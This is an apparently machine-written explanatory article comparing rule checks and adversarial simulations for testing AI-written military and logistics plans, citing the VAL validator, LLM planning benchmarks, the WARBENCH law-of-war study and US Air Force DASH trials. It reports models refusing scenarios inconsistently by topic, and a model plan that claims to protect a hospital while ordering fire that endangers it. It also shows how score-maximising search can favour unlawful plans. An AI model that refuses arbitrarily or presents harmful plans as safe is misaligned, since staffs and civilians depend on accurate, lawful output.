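# Testing machine-generated military and logistics plans: simulated adversaries compared with fixed rule checks

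## What is being tested, and the two ways of testing it

Plan testing is the stage between writing a military or logistics plan and carrying it out, when a staff or a computer program looks for ways the plan could fail. Staffs have long done this with live exercises and wargames. Software, including large language models, can now write plans faster than people can review them, so some of the testing has to be automated. The two main automated methods are rule checks and adversarial simulations, and a plan can pass either one and fail the other. A rule check involves no enemy and compares the plan with fixed conditions, such as whether the unit has the fuel, whether the bridge can take the weight, and whether the law permits the action. An adversarial simulation plays the plan out in a computer model against an opponent that acts to defeat it.

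### Courses of action

Staffs call a candidate plan a course of action, or COA. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) defines it as an option that would achieve, or help achieve, a mission or task and that serves as the basis for a detailed plan. A COA is therefore an outline of which units do what, where and when. Staffs write the full operation plan later, and only for the COA that the commander picks.

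*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) divides planning into four steps. The staff analyses the mission, develops several courses of action (COAs), and analyses them through wargaming, simulation and risk assessment, and then the commander decides. Testing belongs to the third step, and its traditional tool is the wargame, in which people make decisions for both sides and deal with the consequences. According to NATO, the staff should ideally wargame each of its own COAs against two enemy COAs, the "most likely" and the "most dangerous". Three COAs then need six wargames, and NATO concedes that wargaming can take a lot of money, staff and time. It also warns that wargaming results "do not validate or invalidate a COA" but are data points about risk and opportunity.

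A program needs the plan in a stricter form than prose. *AdvPlan-Bench* (Kapanova, Kanhai and colleagues, 2026), a small benchmark of invented scenarios, stores each plan as an objective, an assignment of roles and a chain of actions. Each action has a category, a target and a priority, and the chain can branch, for example into a choice between proceeding and withdrawing. Software can then count the plan's elements, check them against limits and feed them to a simulator.

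### How software produces a plan, and why checking becomes the slow part

In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) built a generator of this kind at the US Army's research laboratory. They put excerpts from military doctrine into a language model's prompt, added the mission information as text and images, and had the model return courses of action (COAs) for a commander to review and approve. The model needs no retraining because the prompt contains everything specific to the mission. *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025) reports a waiting time of seconds.

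Other designs divide the work among several agents. *IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses one agent to propose routes, another to estimate each route's chance of success, losses and duration, and a third to turn the results into a list of timestamped actions for every aircraft. It divides the work because a single model writing the whole plan at once tends to produce text that reads well but breaks physical or resource limits.

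A search program instead tries many sequences of actions in a fast model of the battle and keeps the ones that score well. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, takes this approach in its *SCEPTER* program. Its developers simplify trusted combat models until they run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than real time, in scenarios with up to 10,000 simulated agents. At the lower speed, a simulated day takes less than nine seconds.

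Nobody can review plans at that rate. DARPA acknowledges that people can validate only a limited number of COAs, and it intends to send only the best few to high-fidelity simulators and human reviewers. NATO's ideal is two wargames per COA, so a hundred machine-written COAs would need two hundred wargames. Checking is now the bottleneck, and an automatic test decides which plans people see. A mistake in that test is worse than a mistake in a staff's discussion of three options, because nobody reads the plans the test rejects.

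Outsiders know little about how well any of this works inside defence ministries. Park and colleagues attribute this to security rules and commercial secrecy, which keep most technical details and evaluations of complete systems unpublished. The public evidence is mostly small studies in simplified settings.

### A depot with two roads

A problem small enough to solve by hand shows how the two methods differ. A depot must send 100 tonnes of supplies to a forward base. A north road and a south road lead there, and each can carry 100 tonnes. Plan A sends all 100 tonnes on the north road. Plan B sends 50 tonnes on each road.

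A rule check on these plans would test whether the depot holds the stock, whether the loads add up to 100 tonnes, whether both roads reach the base and whether any road is loaded beyond its capacity. Plans A and B satisfy every condition, so both pass. The check does not show which plan is better, because it was not designed to rank plans.

Real rule checks go well beyond this arithmetic. The most elaborate are formal plan validators, which step through a plan and check that the conditions for each action hold when its turn comes. The result of any rule check depends only on the plan and the listed conditions, not on what an enemy does next, so checking takes little compute and is repeatable. Failures are also easy to use because the program can identify the condition that the plan broke. Huang and colleagues put such a check, called the Validator, directly after their planning agent. When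 a plan fails, the Validator returns the violated constraint, and the agent repairs that part and resubmits the plan.

A simulator keeps a record of the whole situation, such as positions, damage and remaining stocks, and updates it in small steps of time. By convention Blue is the side whose plan is under test and Red is the side that opposes it. Huang and colleagues write the update in a form that fits most simulators:

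next state = T(current state, Blue's actions, Red's actions, chance)

T stands for the simulator's rules of movement, combat and supply. Chance covers everything the simulator decides by a random draw, such as whether a shot hits. A run is one play from start to finish with one set of random draws. A single run is weak evidence because its result depends partly on chance, so the tester repeats it many times and reports the success rate, the share of runs in which the plan achieves its objective. Huang and colleagues also report one minus the success rate, which they call the suppression rate, as a measure of how severe the test was.

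Terms in this literature are ambiguous. Huang and colleagues, for example, use "validator" both for their rule check and for the simulated opponents that they compare with one another. The "traditional rule-based validator" in their headline comparison appears to be one of those opponents, labelled No_Brain, rather than a rule check. They therefore apparently compared one simulated enemy with another, although the phrase suggests that they compared adversarial simulation with rule checking.

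### Random failure

In the first case, there is no enemy, and each road fails independently with probability 0.1, for example because of a flood or a collapsed bridge. Plan A delivers an average of 0.9 × 100 = 90 tonnes. Plan B delivers an average of 0.9 × 50 = 45 tonnes on each road, so its total is also 90. Any other split gives the same average, because sending x tonnes on the north road and 100 − x on the south delivers 0.9x + 0.9(100 − x) = 90. Average tonnage therefore cannot distinguish between the plans when failures are random, however many runs the tester does.

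The plans differ in their spread around that average. Plan A delivers everything in 90% of runs and nothing in the other 10%. Plan B delivers everything in 81% of runs, half in 18% and nothing in 1%. Plan A has the higher success rate if success means delivering all 100 tonnes (90% against 81%), but plan B does if the base can manage on 50 tonnes (99% against 90%). The definition of success therefore determines which plan ranks higher, even before an enemy is added to the test.

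### A scripted enemy and an adaptive one

This example leaves out the random failures and lets Red close one road. A scripted opponent's behaviour is fixed in advance, whatever the plan. If the script says that Red always closes the south road, plan A delivers 100 tonnes and plan B delivers 50, so the test ranks A first. An adaptive opponent chooses its actions based on what the plan does. If Red sees the plan and closes the road whose loss would reduce deliveries most, plan A delivers nothing and plan B still delivers 50 tonnes, so the test ranks B first.

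| Test | Plan A | Plan B | Ranked first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule check | pass | pass | neither |
| Random failures, average | 90 t | 90 t | neither |
| Red always closes the south road | 100 t | 50 t | A |
| Red always closes the north road | 0 t | 50 t | B |
| Red sees the plan and closes one road | 0 t | 50 t | B |
| Red closes both roads | 0 t | 0 t | neither |

Neither plan changed between the rows. Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026) state in *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* that the quality of a COA depends partly on the opponent's response. Plan A fits their description of a plan that is valid and scores highly in isolation but proves brittle once a responder starts to look for counter-plans.

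Scripted opponents are common in military simulators because they are easy to control and reproduce. Huang and colleagues object that a test against one can degenerate into one-sided target shooting, with Blue free to tune its plan against an enemy that never responds. The objection is sound, but a scripted test can still be useful if the script predicts the enemy's behavior well. If Red's forces could physically reach only the south road, a script in which Red always closes that road would be a good description of the enemy, and plan A would be the right choice. Park and colleagues make a similar point about human planning, which relies heavily on the enemy courses of action that intelligence staff predict and can go badly wrong when those predictions fail.

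NATO's "most dangerous" enemy COA also depends on the plan being tested. Red's most dangerous move against plan A is to close the north road, but against a plan that used only the south road, it would be to close the south road. If a staff chooses one most dangerous enemy COA and uses it against all of its own plans, it is testing them against a script, unless the people playing Red are free to depart from it.

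If U(p, r) is what Blue achieves with plan p when Red replies with r, Red's best response to p is the r that minimizes U. Testing against that response gives the plan's guaranteed result. With x tonnes on the north road, the guarantee is the smaller of x and 100 − x, which is largest at x = 50, plan B. Against an enemy that always closes the south road, delivery equals x, so Blue would do best to send everything by the north road instead.

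With two roads, Red can easily find its best reply. A realistic scenario has too many possible replies to try them all, so the tester gives Red a response budget, the number of candidate replies it may try before choosing one. Kapanova and colleagues varied this budget from 1 to 16. In the depot example, suppose Red draws each candidate at random, with north and south equally likely, and then plays the most damaging one it drew. With a budget of one, plan A delivers 50 tonnes on average, the same as plan B, so a tester would report a tie. Plan A's average falls to 25 tonnes with a budget of two and to about 6 with a budget of four, while plan B's stays at 50.

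An adaptive opponent need not play the best response, even with plenty of computing time. In *IFPV*, Red observes the run so far but not Blue's plan, and takes the action that a trained model rates as most probable, which may not be the most damaging. So "adaptive" can describe anything from an enemy that reacts to what it sees during the run to one that has read the whole plan beforehand and searched for its weakest point. The enemy in the depot example is at the far end of this range. If Red had to pick a road there by coin toss, without seeing the plan, it would limit both plans to 50 tonnes on average.

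Huang and colleagues require Blue to follow its plan exactly during the run while Red reacts freely, because the test should measure the plan and not Blue's improvisation. That is a fair reason, but the rule makes the test harsher than a real operation in one respect. A convoy commander who found the north road closed before setting out would try the south road, but under this rule plan A delivers nothing unless it includes that alternative.

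In the last row of the table, the enemy can close both roads, which produces a suppression rate of 100% against either plan. This is the most severe result possible, but it doesn't help the staff choose between the plans.

### What a simulator can leave out

A rule check can also catch a fault that a simulation misses. Plan C adds 20 tonnes of reserve stock to the order and puts all 120 tonnes on the north road. A rule check rejects it at once because the road carries only 100 tonnes. If the simulator's author modelled closures but left out road capacity, the simulator accepts the plan. With random failures only, it reports an average delivery of 108 tonnes, better than A or B. Against the enemy that always closes the south road, it reports 120 tonnes and ranks C first.

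Adding an adaptive enemy does not fix this. When Red closes the north road, plan C delivers nothing, and the simulator gives it the same score of zero as plan A. The score does not show that plan A is workable but has a weakness Red can exploit, while nobody could carry out plan C even without an enemy.

Fast search makes omissions of this kind more dangerous. A staff officer would probably notice a plan that puts 120 tonnes on a 100-tonne road. But a program searching for the highest score in a simulator without capacity limits would favour even larger loads, because 500 tonnes would score higher than 120. The search is also fast because the models are simplified. DARPA's listed methods for SCEPTER include replacing non-linear models of how agents interact with linear ones, and a capacity limit is non-linear, since delivery rises with the load up to 100 tonnes and then stops rising. Nothing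 suggests that SCEPTER drops such limits, and its second stage, which uses a high-fidelity simulator, should catch the mistake if that simulator includes the missing limit.

Validation means establishing that a simulator represents the real world well enough for a stated use. DARPA applies the word to plans and speaks of validating COAs in trusted simulators, whereas NATO insists that wargaming does not validate a COA. The depot example supports NATO's caution, at least until someone has validated the simulator itself, because running plan C ten thousand times would give a very precise average for a delivery that cannot happen.

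A common-sense response is to use both methods, with the rule check first, as Huang and colleagues do. This would deal with all three of these plans, but it would miss a limit that neither the rule check nor the simulator includes, or an enemy action that is not on Red's list. The useful questions about any published test are therefore which faults the method can detect, which it would miss, and what its numbers mean given the opponent, the response budget and the definition of success.

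## Rule checks: plan validators, staff criteria and legal limits

Rule checks work best where someone has written the conditions down exactly. Automated planning is the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. Its researchers have long worked on such checks, and their standard checking program is VAL. Howey, Long and Fox first built it for an international competition between planning programs, whose organisers needed a reliable way to judge several thousand plans (*VAL*, 2004).

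### How a validator steps through a plan

VAL reads plans in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). One PDDL file lists the possible actions, and another gives the starting situation and the goal. Every action has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of putting down a block. The precondition is that the hand is holding the block, and the effects are that the block is on the table and the hand is empty.

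VAL starts from the initial situation and takes the actions in order. If an action's preconditions hold, the program deletes the facts that the action makes false, adds the ones it makes true, updates quantities such as fuel, and checks the next action against the new situation. Howey and colleagues call a plan executable if every action's preconditions hold when its turn comes, and valid if the final situation also satisfies the goal. For example, if every action can be carried out but the truck ends up in the wrong town, the plan is executable but not valid.

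Suppose the goal is to get supplies from a depot to a base, and the truck carrying them must go by way of a bridge. The truck starts with 50 litres of fuel, and each of the two legs uses 30.

| Step | Action | Preconditions | Situation at that point | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Load supplies at the depot | truck and supplies at the depot | both at the depot | supplies on the truck |
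| 2 | Drive from depot to bridge | truck at the depot, at least 30 litres | at the depot, 50 litres | truck at the bridge, 20 litres left |
| 3 | Drive from bridge to base | truck at the bridge, at least 30 litres | at the bridge, 20 litres | precondition fails |
| 4 | Unload at the base | truck at the base, supplies on the truck | truck still at the bridge | cannot happen |

A checker that compared each leg separately with the 50 litres in the tank at the start would pass both. VAL finds the fault because it tracks the fuel used on the first leg.

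VAL can also explain the failure. For a condition on a quantity, it reports the required comparison and the current value, here at least 30 litres against 20. Howey and colleagues give the example of a factory machine whose start action has many preconditions and fails only because nobody has switched the machine on. VAL's advice identifies that one unmet precondition. It generally leaves the choice of remedy to the human planner, because choosing between a refuelling stop, a fuller tank and a shorter route is itself a planning problem. Howey and colleagues automated the repair only for easy cases, such as a condition that only one action could satisfy.

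Plans are harder to check when actions take time and overlap. Howey and colleagues were helping to plan operations for Beagle 2, a Mars lander whose battery charged from sunlight while other activities drained it. A battery can be above its minimum charge at the start and end of an activity but fall below it in between. VAL therefore computes the charge as a function of time and checks whether it ever crosses the limit. The equations can be too hard to solve. The version of VAL described in Howey and Long's *The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1* (2003) could guarantee an answer only if every continuously changing quantity changed linearly, or if all of them followed polynomials and no condition involved a polynomial of degree higher than two. The 2004 version handled polynomials more generally and some exponential functions. Fuel and tonnage are easy to check this way, but a complicated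 physical process might not be.

### What a pass guarantees

A pass proves that the plan, as described, will run to its end and reach the goal, provided that the starting facts are true, every action has exactly the effects listed for it, and nothing else changes the situation. The proof involves no probability. Howey and colleagues point out that an executable plan produces a unique sequence of situations, because the description contains no chance events (and no opponent). A simulator with random draws cannot give the same assurance, because even a plan that succeeds in a thousand runs could fail in the next one.

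The guarantee also assumes that VAL works correctly. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022) presents a second validator, with a mathematical proof that its core follows the formal definition of a valid plan. This validator agreed with VAL in every test case and took at most a second per plan. The paper also reports a flaw in VAL, which can reject valid plans if the user sets its tolerance for timing differences too large. Rejecting a valid plan is safer than accepting an invalid one, and on this evidence bugs in the checker are a minor worry.

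Errors in the description are a much bigger one. *Inferring Robot Task Plans from Human Team Meetings* (2013), which uses VAL on plans for response teams, warns that a description may give the wrong number of responders or leave out constraints that people take for granted. The truck's description could contain both kinds of error. If the planner adds a refuelling stop at the bridge, the corrected plan passes. It would still pass even if the fuel gauge was wrong and the tank held 25 litres at the start, or if the bridge cannot bear a loaded truck and nobody thought to write that down.

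### Plans written by language models

Validators let researchers test language models' planning ability without relying on people to judge whether a plan looks sensible. Valmeekam and colleagues built PlanBench for this purpose. It has about 26,250 prompts in eight kinds of task, from writing a plan to revising one after an unexpected change. The first version used two standard problem families, block stacking and package delivery, along with copies in which misleading words or random strings replaced the normal names. A program translates the model's answer into PDDL, and a validator checks whether the plan is correct.

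The early results were poor. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, reported that only about 12% of GPT-4's plans, on average, ran without errors and reached the goal. Without a worked example, Claude 3 Opus solved 59.3% of ordinary block-stacking problems, but none of the 600 problems with misleading names. Renaming makes no difference to a conventional planning program, so Kambhampati and colleagues concluded that the models were probably retrieving plans they had seen rather than working them out.

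GPT-4 was about as bad at checking solutions as at producing them in graph colouring, a puzzle in which neighbouring points must have different colours. Letting it criticise its own answers made the results worse, because it rejected correct colourings and ended with wrong ones.

Kambhampati and colleagues therefore proposed LLM-Modulo, a loop in which the language model writes a plan, external checkers test it, and the model uses their criticisms to try again. The repair loop in *IFPV* follows the same pattern. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024) explains that the checkers determine whether the resulting plans are correct, while the model determines whether the loop produces any. A sound checker will reject a bad plan however weak the model is, but if the model never produces a workable plan, the loop will run for ever or stop without one.

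Such a loop can let a cheaper model match a more expensive one without costing more overall. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) compared o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length, with the cheaper GPT-4o-mini in a checking loop. On a set of calendar-scheduling problems, o1-mini scored 94% for $2.70, while GPT-4o-mini, with 50 rounds of checking, scored 97% for $2.48.

Recent language models can plan, contrary to earlier claims. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new tasks in eight problem families, many far larger than PlanBench's, and used VAL to check every plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the tasks without any tools. The best conventional planner, which had 30 minutes per task, solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205 and GPT-3.5 none. Models now also solve nearly all of PlanBench. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with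 Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), GPT-5.4 working through a PDDL pipeline solved every problem in three of four PlanBench sets and more than 90% of the fourth, and Gemini-3-flash averaged about 97% with or without the pipeline.

The checker is still needed despite these results. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to produce a valid plan for 115 of the 360 tasks, about a third, and VAL separated the valid plans from the invalid ones. The model also did worse than the best conventional planner on some problems that resemble military logistics. In Rovers, which involves managing resources, the model solved 16 of 45 tasks and the planner solved 34. In Transport the gap was small, 30 against 33.

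Unfamiliar names still cause trouble, though how much depends on the model. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced all names with random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro's total fell by 6%, GPT-5's by 26% and DeepSeek-R1's by 41%. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) tested block-stacking problems whose terms were renamed step by step while the problems themselves stayed the same. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with no renaming to 40.0% with complete renaming. The model never refused a task, so every additional failure was an invalid plan offered as an answer. Military orders are full of unit designations, code words and abbreviations, and a model that relies on familiar names might do worse on them than on problems about trucks and packages, though neither study tested this.

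A more basic reason for caution in applying these scores to a headquarters is that a staff has no ready-made description of the world that is known to be true. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) describes how VAL tests a plan against "ground-truth" files, as all such benchmarks do. Those files are true by definition, because the blocks they describe exist only in the file. A staff has to write its own description from maps, returns and intelligence reports, and a plan that passes the check is only as reliable as that description.

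### The staff's five criteria

Staffs apply their own rule check before wargaming. US joint planning doctrine (Joint Publication 5-0) requires a course of action to be adequate, feasible, acceptable, distinguishable and complete. Software can partly check each of these criteria, though how much it can check varies a lot from one to another.

| Criterion | Question | What software can test | What needs judgement |
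| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adequate | Does the COA accomplish the mission within the commander's guidance? | whether the final situation meets a written goal | whether the written goal is what the commander wants |
| Feasible | Can the force do it with the time, space and resources it has? | fuel, loads, distances, timings | whether the planning figures suit these troops and this weather |
| Acceptable | Is the advantage worth the cost and risk? | fixed ceilings, for example on losses | the trade between cost and advantage |
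| Distinguishable | Does it differ enough from the other COAs? | differences in units, routes and timing | whether those differences matter |
| Complete | Does it cover tasks, forces, deployment, supply, timing and end state? | missing entries | whether the entries are any good |

Feasibility is the criterion closest to what VAL checks, and the truck that runs out of fuel fails it. Completeness is even easier to check if it only means that no box on a form is empty. Validators also routinely check much of adequacy, by testing whether a plan meets the goal condition written in PDDL, but commanders' goals are often hard to express as such a condition. Howey and colleagues note that real goals can be political, ambiguous, secret or likely to change, and that a planning language may be unable to express them. People then write the plan, and VAL can still check whether it is executable.

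A measurable test of distinguishability can pass two plans that are nearly the same. Suppose the staff at the depot with two roads already has plan A, which sends 100 tonnes north, and a program offers plan B, which sends 99 tonnes north and one tonne south. The two plans would pass as different under a test that counts the routes in use, but if Red closes the north road, plan A delivers nothing and plan B delivers only one tonne.

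Acceptability is the hardest criterion to automate because officers weigh costs against advantages using experience they can't fully put into words. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) argues that nobody can feasibly write a sound checker for tasks that rest on such tacit knowledge. It adds that without a checker, people can more easily mistake a language model for a competent critic, because nothing shows when its criticisms are wrong. A staff might well be tempted to have a model grade acceptability because no other program can, but the grade would be an opinion, even if it appeared in the same report as VAL's proofs.

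Acceptability also depends on the enemy. A ceiling on losses is a good rule, but applying it requires an estimate of losses from a simulation, a wargame or an officer's guess.

### Testing plans against the law of war

A plan can be feasible and complete and still be illegal. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, forbids attacks on civilians and protects places such as hospitals. It also forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models respect these limits when they write plans.

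The test uses 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries and places removed and large wars cut down to single engagements. Each scenario includes a legal difficulty, such as a military target next to a protected building. The model being tested must write its own course of action (COA) instead of choosing from a list. Three military law experts turned the legal principles into checklists, and three other language models applied the checklists to each plan and voted. This is still a rule check, but unlike the plan validator VAL, the judging models can misread a plan.

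Li and colleagues tested nine models in January and February 2026. Their compliance score is the share of legal decision points where the model's recommendation was lawful. Their identification rate is the share of applicable legal constraints mentioned in the model's output.

| Model | Constraints identified | Compliance | Scenarios refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.4% | 92.0% | 8.1% |
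| GPT-5.4 Pro | 84.1% | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.3% | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 75.4% | 79.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 70.1% | 75.6% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.2% | 38.5% | 0.7% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 28.7% | 35.0% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.4% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Even the best model gave an unlawful recommendation at about one decision point in twelve. The last three models, which are small enough to run on a laptop in the field, gave unlawful recommendations more often than lawful ones. Compressing them to run faster reduced their compliance further. At the strongest compression, Llama-3.2-3B's compliance fell by about three quarters, from 31.0% to 7.5%, while its tactical quality score fell by about two fifths. The other two small models also lost proportionally more compliance than tactical quality, so testing tactics alone would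 understate the damage from compression.

A model's refusal rate did not reliably indicate its legal caution. GPT-5.4 Pro refused scenarios more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6 but complied with the law less often. The closed commercial models all refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any set in post-Soviet Eurasia. Li and colleagues considered the violence and humanitarian dilemmas in those scenarios just as serious, and they attribute the pattern to filters for sensitive topics.

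Li and colleagues conclude that models break the law mostly because they fail to notice that a constraint applies, since models that identify more constraints also comply more. That correlation is weak evidence on its own, because a more capable model would probably do better on both measures. A separate experiment gives the explanation some support. When the five models that could reason in writing before answering did so, their compliance rose by 3.8 percentage points on average and their tactical scores barely changed.

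The reliability of the scores depends on the models that judged the plans. On a sample of 27 scenarios, models using the experts' checklists agreed with human experts 88.9% of the time, against 71.1% for models that relied on their own legal judgement. They also wrongly judged 6.2% of lawful plans to be unlawful, against 20.0% without the checklists. This is good evidence for writing the rules down first, but the sample is small. The published percentages are consistent with only 13 lawful plans, in which case one mistake would change a judge's false-alarm rate by almost eight percentage points. All three judges were also among the models under test, and one of them ranked first in that test. The checklists limit how much a judge could favour its own plans, but a judge that was not under test would have been better.

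One plan in the benchmark discusses legal limits but still endangers civilians. In the scenario, rebels hold a tall building that shares a courtyard with a crowded maternity hospital, and the government side has to reopen a supply road. DeepSeek-V3.2's plan discusses proportionality, grounds the helicopters and forbids tank fire at the building, but elsewhere it orders troops to shoot at fuel cans on the rebels' vehicles. Li and colleagues point out that vehicles parked in the courtyard could explode next to the hospital and cause the mass casualties that the plan claims to avoid. A checklist that only checks whether the plan mentions the hospital would pass it. To catch the fault, a checker has to connect an order in one paragraph with a location in another, much as VAL connects the fuel used on the first leg with the fuel needed on the second.

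### Why a prohibition should not be part of the score

Someone could instead leave legality to the simulator and let unlawful plans earn bad scores. That works only if the score includes what the law protects, and published scores may not. Huang and colleagues rank plans by a formula of this form:

plan quality = a × success rate − b × cost − c × deviation from the planned path

Here a, b and c are weights, and cost combines Blue's losses with the ammunition it uses. The formula has no term for harm to civilians. The simulator tracks the positions, health and ammunition of the forces and events such as hits, so it has no obvious place to record such harm either.

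An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose the score adds 1 for success, subtracts 0.1 for each lost aircraft, and ignores ammunition and path deviation. A lawful plan that takes the long way round a hospital district succeeds in 60% of runs and loses one aircraft on average, so it scores 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50. A plan that bombards the district to clear a shorter route succeeds in 70% of runs and loses 0.5 aircraft on average, so it scores 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65. The simulator therefore ranks the unlawful plan first. An adaptive enemy could widen the gap by making the long route more dangerous.

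Adding a penalty for violations may not stop an unlawful plan from winning. With a penalty of 0.1, the unlawful plan still leads with 0.55. A penalty of 0.2 lowers its score to 0.45, but an unlawful plan with an 80% success rate and the same losses would then score 0.55 and win. A program that searches thousands of plans is likely to find such a plan if one exists. Only a penalty too large for any gain in success to offset would reliably prevent this, and such a penalty amounts to a prohibition. Rejecting unlawful plans before scoring is simpler, and each rejection comes with a reason that a legal adviser can examine.

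Rule checks suit some parts of the law better than others. It is easy to check a plan against a list of protected sites or banned weapons, although a hospital can lose its protection, so a lawyer may have to review some rejections. Proportionality is harder to check because someone has to weigh expected harm against expected advantage. Disproportionate force was the most common violation in WARBENCH, at 38% of the total, followed by attacks on protected sites at 27%, while restricted weapons made up 11%. The experts' checklists for proportionality break the judgement into smaller questions, but people still have to decide what counts as excessive.

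Some violations also appear only when the plan runs, so a check on the written plan would miss them. For example, Red might retreat into a village that Blue has orders to shell. The simulator could record where every shot lands and apply the same prohibitions to that record, just as VAL tests the battery's minimum charge throughout an activity. The prohibition would still be a fixed rule, applied to simulated events.

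### The enemy's replies

The main objection to rule checks is that nobody can list everything an enemy might do. Huang and colleagues make this objection to traditional wargaming software, whose rules they consider too limited for open-ended tactics and intelligent opponents. The objection applies even more strongly to a check that includes no enemy.

Rules can still cover some enemy actions. For the depot, a staff could require that at least 50 tonnes arrive whichever single road Red closes. Plan A fails this test and plan B passes, so the rule gives the same ranking as the adaptive opponent without a simulation. This works because there are only two cases. With 20 roads and three closures there are 1,140 combinations, which a computer can still check quickly. If Red instead makes ten decisions in a row with five options each, there are almost ten million sequences, and which of them matter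 depends on how Blue's plan unfolds. Checking them all would mean simulating the plan against each sequence, which is a very slow way to choose Red's moves.

The argument for rule checks is that they do a smaller job quickly, repeatably and with a reason for each rejection. At a second per plan, a formally verified validator would check a hundred plans in under two minutes. A simulator might show that a plan failed in 40% of runs, but the staff would still have to find out why. Most of the work in a rule check is writing the description. Kambhampati and colleagues concede that this work can be substantial, but add that someone has to write the simulator too. *Inferring Robot Task Plans from Human Team Meetings* suggests that a team can reuse much of a description from one mission to the next.

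A pass also becomes less useful for choosing between plans as the software that writes them improves. Only 12% of GPT-4's plans were valid, so a validator rejected most of them. Current models can get nearly every plan through on simple problems, especially if they revise each plan until the checker accepts it. If 97 out of 100 plans pass, the check has removed three bad ones, but the staff still has to choose among the other 97, and the main difference between those may be how each would fare against an enemy.

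## Two United States trials: DASH and COA-GPT

Press reports that machines plan better than people rarely explain how the plans were scored or whether the test included an enemy. In the US Air Force's DASH experiments of 2025, the best AI tool reportedly produced workable plans about twice as often as military staff. In 2024, the Army researchers Goecks and Waytowich compared COA-GPT, the Army's plan generator, with a human expert in a simulated battle. The Air Force has published little about its scoring, but Goecks and Waytowich described their test in enough detail to show which faults it could detect.

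### Three experiments in Las Vegas

DASH stands for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. The team developing the Air Force's new command network, the Advanced Battle Management System, ran three of these experiments in 2025. Each covered one step in the work of battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. According to SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, DASH-1 dealt with deciding which actions are possible, permissible and desirable, such as striking a target or resupplying a unit, and DASH-2 with choosing a weapon for each target. In DASH-3, the tools had to produce longer sequences of actions, such as those for a long-range strike.

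The Air Force calls the output of both DASH-2 and DASH-3 a COA, but a DASH-2 COA was much smaller than the kind a NATO staff wargames. It only assigned the available aircraft and weapons to targets already on a list.

Little is public about the results of DASH-1. The Air Force claimed that AI had made planning seven times faster without causing more mistakes, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

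### DASH-2: faster plans with subtle errors

Six companies and one in-house team took part in DASH-2. They watched battle managers work without AI, then had two weeks to build their tools. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team, told reporters that the AI generated ten COAs in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. The AI therefore took about 0.8 seconds per plan and the staff about 320 seconds, a roughly 400-fold difference.

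General Claude also said that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a tool choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy weather. The weapon could suit the target and the aircraft could carry it, so the error shows up only when someone checks the choice against the weather. Breaking Defense pointed out that such errors are harder to catch than absurd ones and take more expertise to correct.

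A rule check could easily catch this error if it had weather data and a rule that the sensor needs a clear view. General Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in all the necessary checks.

Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, written for the Air Force's public affairs office, was more positive and reported that the software's accuracy was on par with human performance. This doesn't contradict General Claude, because the staff's plans could have contained just as many faults. The Air Force does not appear to have published either error rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether both performed well or both performed poorly.

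Henley also reported that, in one case, a single change to an algorithm "would have raised" the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. The wording suggests an estimate made afterwards rather than a second test. Developers who know which recommendations failed can often find a change that would have fixed them, but they need new problems to test whether the change works in general.

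Two of the companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If 70% of those 300 plans are valid, 90 are faulty. At one minute per plan, an officer would need five hours to check all 300, and the eight-second figure does not include this time.

An officer who wanted only one workable plan could stop at the first valid one. At 70% validity, this would take fewer than two checks on average if faults were independent. But faults of the kind General Claude described are not independent. A tool that ignores cloud will make the same mistake in every plan that relies on an infrared weapon, so on a cloudy day the officer could reject a long run of plans before finding a valid one.

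### DASH-3: 97% against 48%

DASH-3 took place in September 2025 with American, Canadian and British operators. Henley reported in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the best tool's solutions showed "97% viability and tactical validity". People took around 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and only 48% of those counted as viable and tactically valid. The machines took less than a minute, and their plans accounted for risk, fuel, time, routes and the mix of forces.

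The 97% is the best score among six companies' tools, picked out after the test, so it overstates how well the tools performed as a group. The Air Force has not released the other tools' scores.

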